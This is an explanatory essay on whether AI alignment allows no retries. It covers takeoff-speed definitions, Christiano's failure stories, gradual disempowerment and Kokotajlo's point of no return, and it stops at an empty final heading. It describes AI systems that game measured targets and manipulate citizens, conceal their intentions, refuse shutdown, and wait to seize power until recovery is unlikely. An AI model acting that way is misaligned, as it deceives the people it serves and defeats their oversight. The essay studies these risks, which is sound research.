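# The no-retries premise as restated by researchers who expect gradual AI progress

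## The claim that alignment allows no retries, and what gradual progress means

AI alignment is the effort to build AI systems that choose and act as their designers intend. Engineers in most fields learn much of what they know from failures. When a boiler bursts, for example, they work out why and add a valve to the next one. The no-retries premise is the claim that alignment will at some point stop allowing this, because some failure would leave people unable to correct it and try again. They would therefore have to avoid that failure the first time it becomes possible.

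Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the premise its best-known form in his 2022 essay "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) In the third item on the list, he writes that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try" at running an AI at a dangerous level of intelligence, meaning a level at which an unaligned system kills everybody on Earth. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes this item at length in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024) and takes it as the standard version of the premise.

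Yudkowsky gives several examples of systems past that level. One is smart enough to build molecular machinery and has its operators' permission to do so. Another lacks permission but gets onto the internet and pays a person to mix the ingredients. A third breaks into enough computers to build something smarter than itself. To illustrate the lack of retries, he imagines researchers who travel back four years each time an AI destroys everything. With unlimited retries, he thinks, they would learn within a hundred years which of their ideas worked.

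In the same item, Yudkowsky concedes that researchers can gather "all sorts of information beforehand" from weaker systems, because nobody dies when those go wrong. Summaries often omit this. He accepts that experiments can help solve alignment, but argues that they stop short of the dangerous case, where a bad enough failure would leave nobody to learn from it. Whether the safe experiments teach enough is a separate dispute. He also doesn't think the failure has to be instantaneous. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, he points out that the German army entered France in 1940 one battalion after another, and France still got no second attempt.

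### The argument as premises

Carlsmith restates the item with the help of a term from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). An AI system has a *decisive strategic advantage* if it would succeed in killing or disempowering all humans, were it to try. To disempower humanity is to take from nearly all humans, permanently, any control over their collective future. With that term the single-moment version of the no-retries premise comes out as follows:

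1. At some point somebody will run an AI system that has a decisive strategic advantage.
2. If that system is misaligned, it will use the advantage, and afterwards nobody will be in a position to try again.
3. So the system has to be aligned the first time somebody runs it.

The critical try is the first time such a system operates. More generally, a critical try is any occasion when misaligned AI would cause a failure that prevents all further attempts.

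Carlsmith doubts that anyone will ever run such a system, and he thinks people should work to make sure no one does. If power, including power exercised through AI, stays widely spread and defensive technology keeps improving, perhaps no single system will ever be able to overpower everyone else. He also admits that "has the advantage" is a simplification, because a takeover attempt succeeds with some probability. There may be no clear threshold, with each new system just somewhat more likely to succeed than the last. The people running these systems may not know when the critical try is under way. Even if they get through it, someone may then build a more powerful system that also has to be aligned.

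"Aligned" has a fairly narrow meaning in this argument. People are safe from an AI below the threshold because it could not take over even if it tried, but above the threshold they are safe only because it chooses not to. Alignment here means getting those choices sufficiently right, so a system could be rude, or wrong about history, and still count as aligned. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, describes the relevant failure more exactly as a system trying to gain or keep power in ways its designers did not intend, because of problems with its objectives. A program that crashes and takes a power station down with it has done damage, but it isn't trying to gain or keep control.

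The three steps above establish that misalignment in a sufficiently powerful system would be irretrievable, but not that it is likely. That requires separate reasons to think alignment is hard. Carlsmith illustrates the difference with a bottle of water. The first sip from a new bottle is a critical try with respect to whether it contains a deadly poison, since you will not learn from the failure if it does. People don't worry about this because poison is so unlikely.

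The no-retries premise also doesn't imply that the builders must reach a particular level of skill. For example, one worry is that a system might be *scheming*, which means pretending to be aligned in order to get power later. Ordinary training might not produce schemers, in which case the critical try would go well even if nobody had worked out how to remove scheming. Trying would still be a frightening gamble for anyone who didn't know this in advance.

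### What "takeoff" can mean

None of the premises mentions speed. Even so, many people associate the argument with a sudden leap, in which an AI goes from unimpressive to unstoppable before anyone can react. Researchers call the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it the *takeoff*, and a good deal of confusion comes from packing several claims into that word. Carlsmith's 2021 report separates five of them:

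- **Fast takeoff.** The transition takes very little time.
- **Discontinuous takeoff.** The transition goes much faster than an extrapolation of past trends would have predicted.
- **Concentrated takeoff.** One actor or group ends up with far more powerful AI than anyone else. The "actor" may be a misaligned AI system itself.
- **Intelligence explosion.** AI helps to produce better AI, which helps to produce better AI again, and for some period this loop makes capabilities grow explosively.
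- **Recursive self-improvement.** One particular system improves *itself*, then uses its improved abilities to do so again.

One of these claims can be true when another is false. An intelligence explosion might involve thousands of systems doing research for many companies, none of them modifying its own code. Recursive self-improvement might run for a few rounds and then stall. A takeoff can also be fast without any feedback loop. Carlsmith mentions Bostrom's idea of a "hardware overhang", in which the computing power is already in place when the software that can use it arrives.

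Of the five, concentration matters most directly to the single-moment version, because a lone system has to get ahead of everyone else and their AI. Speed and discontinuity matter partly because they make getting ahead easier. A lead of a few months gives a developer little advantage if the field takes decades to move, but it may give an enormous one if the whole transition takes a few months. Carlsmith reports that some people he has talked to assume that the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI requires some combination of the five. He disagrees, and his own argument assumes none of them.

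The difference between fast and discontinuous progress is the easiest of these distinctions to miss. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates it with a simple case. Suppose AI can substitute perfectly for human workers, so that world output is human output plus AI output, and suppose AI output triples every year. The table shows the result with human output fixed at 100.

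| Year | AI output | World output | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

AI output grows by the same factor every year, so anyone plotting it on a logarithmic scale would draw a straight line and predict the next point correctly. Yet the world economy takes only about four years to go from an unremarkable year to one in which it doubles, so the change is fast even though it is continuous.

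### Christiano's measure of a slow takeoff

Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) summarises his categories as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expects AI progress to be gradual, proposed a different measure in a 2018 blog post, "Takeoff Speeds". He defines takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He adds that similar relations should hold at other scales, such as an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling.

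World output doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of nearly 3% a year. Doubling in four years would take about 19% a year. Christiano therefore predicts several years of growth far outside modern experience before growth becomes truly wild. He reasons that before anyone has an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will have a slightly worse one that is already useful enough to change the economy.

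The research group AI Impacts searched estimates of past world output for exceptions to this pattern, meaning any doubling that did not follow an earlier doubling at most four times as long. They found two. World output doubled between 4,000 and 3,000 BC without having doubled in any earlier 4,000-year stretch, and it probably did something similar between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, around the start of agriculture. The Industrial Revolution does not show up as an exception. This gives Christiano some support, but not much, because estimates of output in 10,000 BC are very rough and the record contains too few doublings to show much about how a new kind of technology will behave.

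The economy in the table narrowly satisfies Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff. Output grows from 101.2 to 200 over the four years before its first one-year doubling, and ordinary growth in human output would push that past a full doubling. If AI output quadrupled every year instead, the trend would be just as smooth, but output would grow by only about half in the four years before its first one-year doubling, or by about two-thirds with ordinary human growth included. That takeoff would not count as slow. So his definition measures how steeply growth ramps up and is only a rough guide to whether there was a jump.

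The word "slow" has caused confusion. A takeoff that Christiano calls slow might be over in a handful of years, which Bostrom would call moderate. One LessWrong post is titled *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*. The "even faster" refers to Christiano's point that if weaker AI is already transforming the economy, the world changes *sooner* than it would if nothing much happened until the final breakthrough. The post proposes "smooth" and "sharp" as replacements. The researcher Tom Davidson avoids the labels and estimates how long it will take to get from AI that could automate 20% of jobs to AI that could automate all of them, according to *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. "Gradual" is safer than "slow", provided it means progress without a large jump over the earlier trend and implies nothing about the number of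 years.

Yudkowsky does not accept that progress will look gradual in any way that helps. He went through Christiano's post line by line in September 2021, and in the transcript of their exchange he forecasts instead that growth will stay around 5% a year until everybody falls over dead. He grants that one can always find some quantity that changed smoothly along the way, but objects that smooth change in the technology need not produce smooth change in its effects. For example, an AI that can hide 95% of what its actions mean from its operators does nothing suspicious, because it would get caught. A slightly later version, perhaps only hours later, can hide everything and so it acts, which means a tiny gain in ability has completely changed the AI's behaviour.

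*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (also on Astral Codex Ten) recounts Christiano's answer that AI companies are trying hard to make their systems useful. If some easy change would make a product ten times better, they will find it early, so few large gains should remain for a later system to make all at once. That seems a good reason to expect the economic value of AI to rise without many huge jumps. It less obviously answers the example about concealment, where the jump is in what the AI decides to do. Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

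### Why would correction ever stop working?

If Christiano is broadly right that AI progress will be gradual, the no-retries premise looks much less secure. Carlsmith uses the word *correction* for what happens when people notice that an AI system is seeking power in unintended ways and prevent it from gaining or keeping that power. His easy case is a laboratory that catches a system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. Gradual progress should produce many cases like this early on, while the systems are still weak and clumsy.

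Ben Garfinkel, a researcher whom Carlsmith quotes, argued in 2020 that if progress is quite gradual and misalignment is a real problem, people should notice the problem well before it becomes catastrophic. They would then have enough warning to work on solutions, and presumably would not press on with systems that keep failing in horrible and confusing ways. The Astral Codex Ten essay on Yudkowsky and Christiano describes the same hope that a slow takeoff would leave time to test AIs slightly below human level and bring governments on board, so people would not have to get everything right ahead of time.

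The argument from gradual progress is strong, though it may not settle the question. If each generation of AI is only a little more capable than the one before, and failures come early and small, people will already have caught and corrected the previous generation's failures. For the no-retries premise to hold, people would have to correct one failure and then be unable to correct the next, even though the systems responsible for the two might be barely distinguishable.

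## Christiano: institutions run by AI that people can no longer take back

As people hand AI more of their work, society can change a good deal even between two successive generations of AI that are almost identical. People may then be unable to correct a failure that they could have corrected a year earlier. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) tells two stories about how this could happen. He thinks they are more realistic than the usual image of catastrophe, in which one powerful and malicious system surprises its creators and soon has an advantage nobody can match.

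In the story Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", AI gets better at hitting measurable targets, and those targets gradually diverge from what people want. In "going out with a bang", AI systems that seek influence spread through the economy and behave well until society could no longer recover if they began to misbehave. Both stories assume that people have failed to solve alignment.

In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan (2021), Christiano compared a misaligned AI to a bad employee. A company can survive one bad employee, but he asked listeners to imagine ten misaligned AIs for every living person, doing virtually all the important thinking, including in armies.

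### Getting what you can measure

If you want Bob to vote for Alice, you can try fifty messages, see which ones work, and send him the best. But if you want to help Bob figure out whether voting for Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, you have no quick way to tell whether you succeeded, so you can't rely on trial and error and have to understand what you are doing.

Christiano thinks machine learning will widen the gap between these two kinds of task, because it can search enormous numbers of strategies for the one that scores best. Today people steer society partly by talking about the future they want and reasoning about how to get there. He expects such reasoning to grow steadily weaker compared with strategies developed by trial and error.

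Law enforcement appears in both of his stories, so take an imaginary city with 10,000 crimes a year. Victims report 60% of them, so the police record 6,000. The mayor wants that figure down to 4,800 and gives the job to an AI system that assigns patrols and handles reports. The system could prevent 2,000 crimes, leaving 8,000, of which victims would report 4,800. It could also make the reporting form so tedious that only 48% of victims finish it. All 10,000 crimes would still happen, but the mayor would see the same figure of 4,800. If tedious forms are cheaper than patrols, a system that keeps whatever lowers the count will end up with tedious forms, even if it isn't hostile to anyone.

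At first the city can correct this. A journalist notices, and the mayor adds a survey that asks random residents whether they have been victims of crime. Christiano expects a period like this, in which people spot such problems, improve the measures and impose restrictions as they go. But the AI now optimises for the survey too, and it may find that fewer residents say they were victims if an officer makes a reassuring call the week before. The city adds another check, and the cycle repeats. Designing good checks gets harder each time, until people can't do it by reasoning alone and hand it to AI too. That AI also needs a measurable goal, such as the share of residents who trust the crime statistics. In Christiano's version, the police end up hiding their failures, suppressing complaints, and manipulating citizens into feeling safe.

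He describes the same drift in business and government. Companies pursue profit until it comes mostly from manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors still nominally own shares, but their advisers manipulate them into believing that their money is changing the world. Legislators pass laws that look like solutions, and citizens gradually lose the ability to see which problems remain.

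Christiano writes that there may never be a discrete moment when people agree that things have gone wrong. The closest he comes to locating a point of no return is the stage when fixing the measures has itself become a trial-and-error process aimed at something easy to measure. After that, millions of AI systems together work against any large attempt at repair. A reform candidate in the imaginary city would get her polling, press coverage and legal advice from systems optimised for something other than telling her the truth. Residents could still vote to scrap the police software, but they would have no reliable way to find out that they should.

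Many people in the story sense that something is wrong. Christiano expects populist pushes for reform that are badly aimed. Some countries may actually slow AI down, but he thinks they would quickly fall behind economically and militarily. Meanwhile, people are getting richer, and well-informed observers can reasonably argue that AI is no worse than ordinary corporate lobbying.

The early steps are easy to believe, since schools and police forces have long gamed their targets. The claim that repair must eventually fall behind is more speculative. An auditor with a truthful assistant as capable as the police department's software might keep up indefinitely. Christiano rules this out only by assuming that nobody has worked out how to build such an assistant.

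### Behaving well until it stops paying

The bang story begins with machine learning, which tries out huge numbers of *policies* (rules for choosing what to do) and refines those that perform well. Once some of these policies understand the world in detail, a policy that seeks influence for its own sake will also perform well, because good performance is how a system gets deployed and trusted. People can't tell it apart from a policy that simply does its job by looking at the training score.

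Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. Many goals give a system a reason to seek influence, while the goal its designers intended is a narrow target, so such systems may be common. But training changes a policy a little at a time, and a system might already be doing roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve its score. He thinks it very plausible that influence-seeking appears by default. He also thinks it possible, though less likely, that it appears almost every time even when developers try hard to prevent it.

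Such systems are difficult to remove once they exist. If people give more responsibility to software that seems honest, seeming honest becomes the best way for software to gain responsibility. Christiano compares attempts to suppress influence-seeking to an immune system. They work only if those doing the suppressing can outthink the influence-seekers. When AI is more sophisticated than people, AI has to do most of the suppressing, and some of that AI may also be influence-seeking.

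Early on, these systems gain influence by being useful and looking harmless, though they still fail occasionally. Christiano imagines an automated company that takes the money and runs, and a law enforcement system that starts seizing resources and defending itself when people try to shut it down. People contain these failures and broadly understand the danger. They may still put off an expensive response until they get a clear *warning shot*, a failure they catch and contain that shows a larger problem exists. If they are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one.

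The situation becomes dangerous when society could no longer recover from a *correlated automation failure*, in which many AI systems in different roles fail at about the same time and each failure makes the others worse. Until then, an influence-seeking system that broke its instructions would lose its influence. Once society can't recover, the system can expect to keep some, so it has less reason to keep following its instructions.

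A simple calculation (not in Christiano's essay) shows how abrupt this change could be. Suppose breaking away gives a system ten times as much influence as behaving does if people fail to recover, and none if they succeed. Breaking away then gives the system more influence on average once the chance of recovery falls below 90%. That chance might slip from 99% to 95% to 91% over several years while the system behaves perfectly. At 89% the system would break away, even if the AI had not improved at all since 91%. The people running the system would have only its past conduct to judge by, and that would look excellent.

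Some years later, AI runs the imaginary city's police, its power grid and most of its hospital's logistics. In a neighbouring town, the police system refuses a shutdown order. State troopers, who still have human dispatchers and working radios, cut the system's power and restore order within a day. The city buys better monitoring, which is also AI, and within a few years the troopers have automated their dispatching too.

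Then a serious cyberattack hits the region. The grid software starts to fail under conditions unlike anything in its training. The police system and the troopers' new dispatching system stop following orders. Repair crews need police protection to reach the substations, and the police need electricity, but neither is available. Each of these institutions had been the backup for the others. Christiano expects frightened people to fail too, making the breakdown worse.

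The point of no return comes when recovery from such a failure becomes impossible, whether or not the failure has begun. Christiano thinks this would probably coincide with a war, a natural disaster or a major cyberattack. A crisis weakens a society's ability to recover, so that ability is likely to first fall too low during one, and the same crisis can set off the failures. The dependence on AI that made recovery impossible would have built up in the calmer years before the crisis.

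Ordinary disasters can also knock out power and policing together, but in Christiano's view this one also leaves behind many influence-seeking systems that are too sophisticated for people to get rid of. He also describes a version without visible destruction, in which military leaders give an order and nobody carries it out. They panic and try to respond, but their response relies on the same automated institutions. The AI systems need not have conspired in either case, since each can have its own reason to stop cooperating at the same moment.

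### What changes is how much people depend on AI

No step in either story requires one AI system to be much more capable than the last. In the whimper story, AI keeps getting somewhat better at hitting targets while people give it more institutions to run. In the bang story, society's ability to cope without AI declines until it crosses a threshold. Christiano can therefore believe in both gradual progress and a point of no return. He told Yudkowsky in 2022 that he accepts the need to get the first critical try right.

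Gradual progress makes these scenarios more likely, because they depend on people deploying AI widely, and *What failure looks like* notes that wide deployment becomes less likely the faster things move. With a fast enough takeoff, Christiano's expectations come closer to the stereotype, because the same problems would occur inside one AI laboratory. He thinks rapid progress makes everything more dangerous, but he would be scared even with several years to spare.

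In his interview with Filan, Christiano gives two reasons why people couldn't simply take the work back. First, they may have nobody else to give it to. A company or country that returned to human labour would get much less done, and getting everyone to return at once could be a very hard coordination problem. Second, people may not know whether things are going well until it is too late. With 10 billion humans and 100 billion human-level AI systems, a bad outcome might mean that the AI systems have taken over the machinery people would need to delegate to someone else. Christiano thinks violent conflict could result if people pushed back hard, but in his default picture they just understand less and less of what is going on. He compares them to a very rich person whose instructions to subordinates never lead to anything, and who can't find out whom to hold responsible.

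He also mentions a risk that he considers close to misalignment because it also allows few tries. If AI changes how people talk and think about what they value, society may settle on values that its earlier members would have rejected. By then everyone is content, and there is nobody outside the system to call it a mistake and start over.

Christiano still doesn't expect disaster. He guesses that alignment failures make the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation, taking into account the chance that people solve the problem. He uses the stories to explain how gradual progress could end in a failure that people can't retry after, and he admits that any precise version of such a catastrophe is very unlikely to come true.

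### Gradual disempowerment

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes an argument that resembles the whimper story but puts less weight on bad measurements. The paper first came out in January 2025 under the title "Gradual Disempowerment" and appeared that year at ICML, a major machine learning conference. It argues that large social systems serve people partly because people control them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without people and so have to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate.

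Companies pay wages because they need workers, and they make things people want because workers spend those wages. If AI does the work more cheaply, wages shrink and companies have less reason to serve human customers. AI also takes over decisions about what to produce and where to invest.

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. A government that treats its citizens badly enough risks losing that support. The paper points to *rentier states*, which live on income from resources such as oil and so depend less on their citizens' work. A government that taxes AI companies and relies on automated police could be in a similar position.

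**Culture.** People have always produced a culture's stories, beliefs and fashions, so a culture whose members stopped working or having children would not last long. If AI can produce and spread ideas by itself, that limit no longer applies, and ideas may spread even if they are bad for people.

Losses in one system make losses in the others more likely. Automated companies fund lobbying and media, which make further automation seem normal. Voters who have come to see human decision-making as slow and unsafe then resist less when governments hand decisions to AI. In turn, a government that no longer needs its citizens has less reason to protect their incomes.

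This is also why the authors think the loss could become effectively irreversible. People now use one system to repair another, as when voters elect a government to rein in companies or journalists expose a corrupt ministry. If all three weaken together, people have no healthy institution left to repair the others. This can happen without any AI system seeking power, whereas the bang story depends on systems that seek it.

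People routinely hand decisions to doctors, ministers and software without being disempowered. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment. People must lose meaningful influence over where civilisation is heading, and they must permanently lack any realistic means of getting it back. Neither dependence on AI nor a temporary loss of control is enough. People could also keep control of what they care about without controlling AI systems directly, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) provides a framework for this possibility. The no-retries premise concerns the second condition, which critics of Kulveit and colleagues mostly doubt would ever be met.

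The argument also adds to the cases people would have to get right. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz considers gradual disempowerment a major problem even in worlds where humanity would otherwise have survived, including those where people align a superintelligence on the first try. He knows of no good solution.

### Would aligned advisers warn people in time?

A natural objection is that if AI systems really do what their users want, people would ask them for warning. Someone about to lose control of a company could ask an AI adviser where events are heading, hear that she will soon be powerless, and change course. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a long critique on the Alignment Forum, applies this objection to the few dozen people who control the leading AI companies and the governments of the United States and China. With truthful assistants to warn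 them and help them negotiate, why would they compete so fiercely that they all end up powerless?

Another version of the objection is about design. A LessWrong commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argues for *corrigible* AI, meaning AI that accepts correction. It would work as an extension of its user, like a prosthetic leg, instead of carrying the user around on a sedan chair. The commenter concedes that this idea is still far from a technical plan.

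One reply is based on competition between, for example, two firms whose managers decide each week whether to stay in charge. One firm tells its AI to make the company as powerful as possible. The other gives the same instruction but insists that its managers keep the final say. If people are slower and make worse decisions than the AI, the firm without human managers will tend to win, and an adviser who warned the other firm's managers of this would have been telling the truth. However, the example shows only that managers stop managing. The winning firm's shareholders may still collect its profits and spend them as they like, and more than one firm can survive.

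The pressure looks harder to escape in war. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) applies the argument to armed forces, where failing to adopt a better AI system may look irresponsible. As AI does more of the work, operations become too complex for officers to oversee meaningfully. The paper suggests that each country might insist that its *adversaries* keep humans in control of their weapons. That would give competing states a shared reason to stop, though an agreement would still need a way to check compliance.

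An adviser can also gain control without authority to act. According to *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a system that can only talk gains influence as its user stops second-guessing it, and its own answers affect how quickly that happens. Even if a developer checks before launch that no single answer can do much harm, a user who double-checks everything in January may follow advice automatically by December, when the same answer can do far more damage. This matters a great deal if the adviser is only mostly aligned, but less if it is fully aligned, because its user would then be relying on something trustworthy.

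The Alignment Forum critic also tries to make the best case for the other side. In that scenario, people come to prefer AI that flatters them and plays down long-term risks, so companies stop selling truthful AI. The people who still want the truth are a shrinking minority whose warnings others hear as attacks. The critic finds this more convincing than expected, but still guesses that all humans losing power despite alignment being solved is about a tenth as likely as either a catastrophe from misalignment or an extreme concentration of power among a few people.

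### Owners and voters

*thoughts on gradual disempowerment* points out that if no humans work and AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems earn wages, developers can keep making more of them, and competition may push those wages down to the cost of running them. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50% and give the money to citizens. People with money would still decide what sells, so they would keep some control over culture.

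This is a good objection to any account in which people lose their economic power merely because they stop working, but it depends on AI serving its owners well. The investors in Christiano's scenario also own shares in very profitable companies, and the shares do them little good. In the critic's own strongest argument for disempowerment, owners who want to stay competitive have to use AI systems that give them a tiny benefit and divert over 99% of the value to worthless ends. Such systems are misaligned even though they don't try to seize power. The objection is therefore much weaker against disempowerment by AI that is persistently but slightly misaligned than against disempowerment by fully aligned AI.

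The critic also accepts that a small number of owners and officials might end up with nearly everything. That would count as disempowerment if the term means that nearly all humans permanently lose control, and most people would have no second chance. But if AI faithfully serves a few dozen people, alignment hasn't failed. Such an outcome would support a no-retries claim about politics, and it would call for different remedies.

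*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, makes a similar argument based on voting. It proposes legal entities called A-corps for AI agents and considers whether they would speed up human disempowerment by accumulating resources. It argues that taxes can redistribute some of the wealth and that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

Kulveit and colleagues worry, though, that even if nobody abolishes elections, votes will carry less weight once the state can manage without its citizens' work. A right to vote helps if voters can learn what is happening, agree on a change, and find officials and machines that will carry it out. Legal control gives people somewhere to start, and they would be much worse off without it, but it doesn't by itself show that the means of recovery still work.

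### Resistance, and the chance to respond

People might also resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios treat society as passive, because they include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow things down. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. Today's displaced workers are often skilled professionals who may be better able to organise, and Hollywood writers have already gone on strike over AI. Jedlička also expects the United States, the European Union and China to diverge because their laws and institutions differ, which would make a single worldwide slide less likely. The largest disruptions may even come before the technology does, as people react to what they expect of it. He calls this kind of break a "social singularity".

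Jedlička is right that these accounts pay little attention to conflict, although Christiano does include populist pushes for reform and countries that slow down. The historical record supports Jedlička only modestly, and he acknowledges that the riots often had short-lived effects. The machine-breakers also lived in an economy that still needed workers. A strike hurts an employer who can't replace the strikers, and a revolt threatens a government whose soldiers might join it. Both lose force as AI takes over the work and the policing, so resistance should be most effective early, when it may seem least urgent. If countries take different paths, there could still be a second chance, since one country might watch another go wrong and choose differently. Christiano's whimper story therefore depends heavily on his prediction that cautious countries would fall behind, which he asserts without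 much argument.

*preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether civilisation is organised around human flourishing even now. If it isn't, the decline may have begun long before AI, which would make it harder to say how much influence people still have to lose and to recognise a point of no return when it came.

The Alignment Forum critic also raises the objection most directly relevant to retries. Gradual disempowerment would unfold over years, the critic argues, so people could respond to problems as they appear, with powerful AI to help them. Garfinkel's argument about early warning is similar.

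The critic adds that the process needs an odd, intermediate level of alignment. If AI is badly misaligned, the ordinary danger of power-seeking comes first, and if it is well aligned, it can help fix whatever is going wrong. Millions of AI researchers thinking a hundred times faster than humans would have years to turn mostly aligned systems into well-aligned ones. The intermediate level might still persist if alignment gets harder as AI and its work become more complex, or if companies put little effort into research that makes their products look bad.

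This objection seems right about the part of the process that people can see. A city that notices its crime figures are false can investigate, and a country that notices wages collapsing can change its taxes. The objection is weaker against the whimper story, in which the institutions that would raise the alarm also fail, while most people are still getting richer.

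## Kokotajlo: the point of no return comes before the takeover

In both of Christiano's stories, people lose the ability to recover before it is obvious that AI has taken anything over. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, generalizes this point in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, a short post from October 2020. He often explained the idea to people planning their careers. Someone who expects AI to take over in fifteen years might think there is time for a plan that needs twelve years to produce results. If the last real chance to prevent the takeover comes in ten years, those results will come two years too late.

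Kokotajlo focuses on the *point of no return*, which he defines as the day when people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. He thinks this might come years before AI systems have firm political control of the world, which is what "AI takeover" usually suggests. It might also come years before the milestones that forecasters like to use, such as world output doubling in four years.

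Kokotajlo quotes Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies risks to humanity's survival and had already said much the same about such risks in general. Ord's example is climate change, where the effects lag so far behind the causes that people could pass the point of no return before the worst of the damage. He recommends focusing on "the time of action", when people can still do something, instead of the time of the catastrophe.

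### Three ways to be too late

In the first of Kokotajlo's three examples, a laboratory has built a superhuman AGI but keeps it locked up because nobody knows how to align it. Other developers will soon build and deploy their own versions, and there isn't enough time to convince them of the danger. The laboratory will have only its own unaligned system to oppose them with. The conquest of the world might still take years, but Kokotajlo thinks it is already too late to prevent it.

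This is the closest of the three to the single-moment version, since it involves a system that could overpower everyone. But the careful laboratory loses without ever running its system, whereas in the single-moment version people fail by running a misaligned one. The laboratory needed a working alignment method before its rivals caught up, so the deadline passed before anyone made the critical try.

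In the second example, weak and narrow AI systems, rather than AGI, have spread through the economy and are starting to drive a slow takeoff. Their capabilities are improving much faster than alignment techniques. The systems make so much money that political opposition is too strong to slow down or to keep AI out of positions of power. People wish they had built a political movement earlier, when the opposition was weaker.

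For example, imagine a law requiring a human operator to approve every major decision by an AI that runs a power grid. When only two utilities use such systems, the law inconveniences only those two companies. Ten years later, every utility has dismissed its control-room staff, so the same law would raise everyone's electricity bill. Parliament could still pass it, but hardly anyone would vote for it.

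In the third example, AI isn't very good at anything except persuasion. Factions with more money and data have better persuasion tools, and they have made everything so tribal that there is no hope that governments or AI companies will take the risk seriously. Or perhaps the community of people worried about AI has itself fallen apart, or become worse at finding the truth.

The third example gives the least support to the no-retries premise. No AI system in it seeks power, and officials could still switch off any system, but they can't be persuaded to. A serious enough warning shot might change their minds. The loss would be permanent only if the confusion lasted until much more dangerous systems arrived. That could happen, especially if the same tools can be used to explain the warning shot away, but the post doesn't argue for this.

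### Economic growth may be a late signal

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, also from 2020, Kokotajlo argues that watching the economy could easily fail to warn people of the point of no return, because that point may come years before growth speeds up. One reason to watch the economy is that Christiano uses it to measure takeoff speed, comparing a four-year doubling of world output with a one-year doubling.

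Kokotajlo argues that certain AI capabilities would speed up the economy and certain capabilities would cause a point of no return, each after some delay. Anyone who expects the two events to arrive together has to show that the capabilities are closely related and that the delays are similar. For example, AI able to transform industry might appear in 2030 but take six years to affect the growth figures, while AI able to win a political struggle might appear in 2032 and take one year to cause a point of no return. The point of no return would then come in 2033 and the growth in 2036, even though the economically useful AI appeared first.

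Kokotajlo offers several reasons to expect the political route to be quicker. Speeding up the world economy probably means automating many jobs, so the AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces. But a single AI acting as the power behind a political faction could be worth using even if it cost a million dollars a day. New products also need testing and factories, and they have to compete with established companies. Wars can be faster, as when Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.

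An unaligned AI might not need a war if it can neutralise its opposition, which Kokotajlo described in 2020 as "a tiny group of researchers and weirdos" who write blog posts. If the method used to align the AI is defective, many respected people will probably still insist that the method worked, and the AI will only have to support them.

Other routes in the post need no scheming AI. A company that dismisses the risk could use its latest AI tools to win the argument. Superpowers in a cold war might hoard their best AI, so that the world economy gets little benefit from it. Destruction may also be easier than growth. Kokotajlo points out that dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, but none could accelerate world growth.

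He cites European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. Yet world output was still roughly on the trend it had followed since antiquity. The Industrial Revolution began around 1760, and growth only really picked up around 1850. Someone watching world output in 1700 for signs of a shift in power would have seen nothing unusual, although by then people outside Europe could do little to stop that shift.

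The colonial precedent shows that a huge shift in power can happen without a jump in output. It is weaker evidence that such shifts are permanent, because most of the colonies later became independent. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on such analogies, and he admits that colonialism has no obvious counterpart to an alignment failure.

One objection is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can cause a point of no return, so some extra growth should come first. Kokotajlo replies that noticeably faster growth might require automating something like 30% of the tasks people do. By then, he thinks, AI could well be able to cause at least one point of no return. That is possible, but he doesn't derive the 30%, and his reply is weaker if AI spreads quickly. Software can reach millions of customers without anyone building a factory, so the delay before growth might be months instead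 of years.

Kokotajlo doesn't claim that his arguments are conclusive. The point of no return could also come at the same time as faster growth, or years after it. His case against relying on growth to judge when that point arrives is therefore much stronger than his case for any particular order of events.

### What this does to the definition of a slow takeoff

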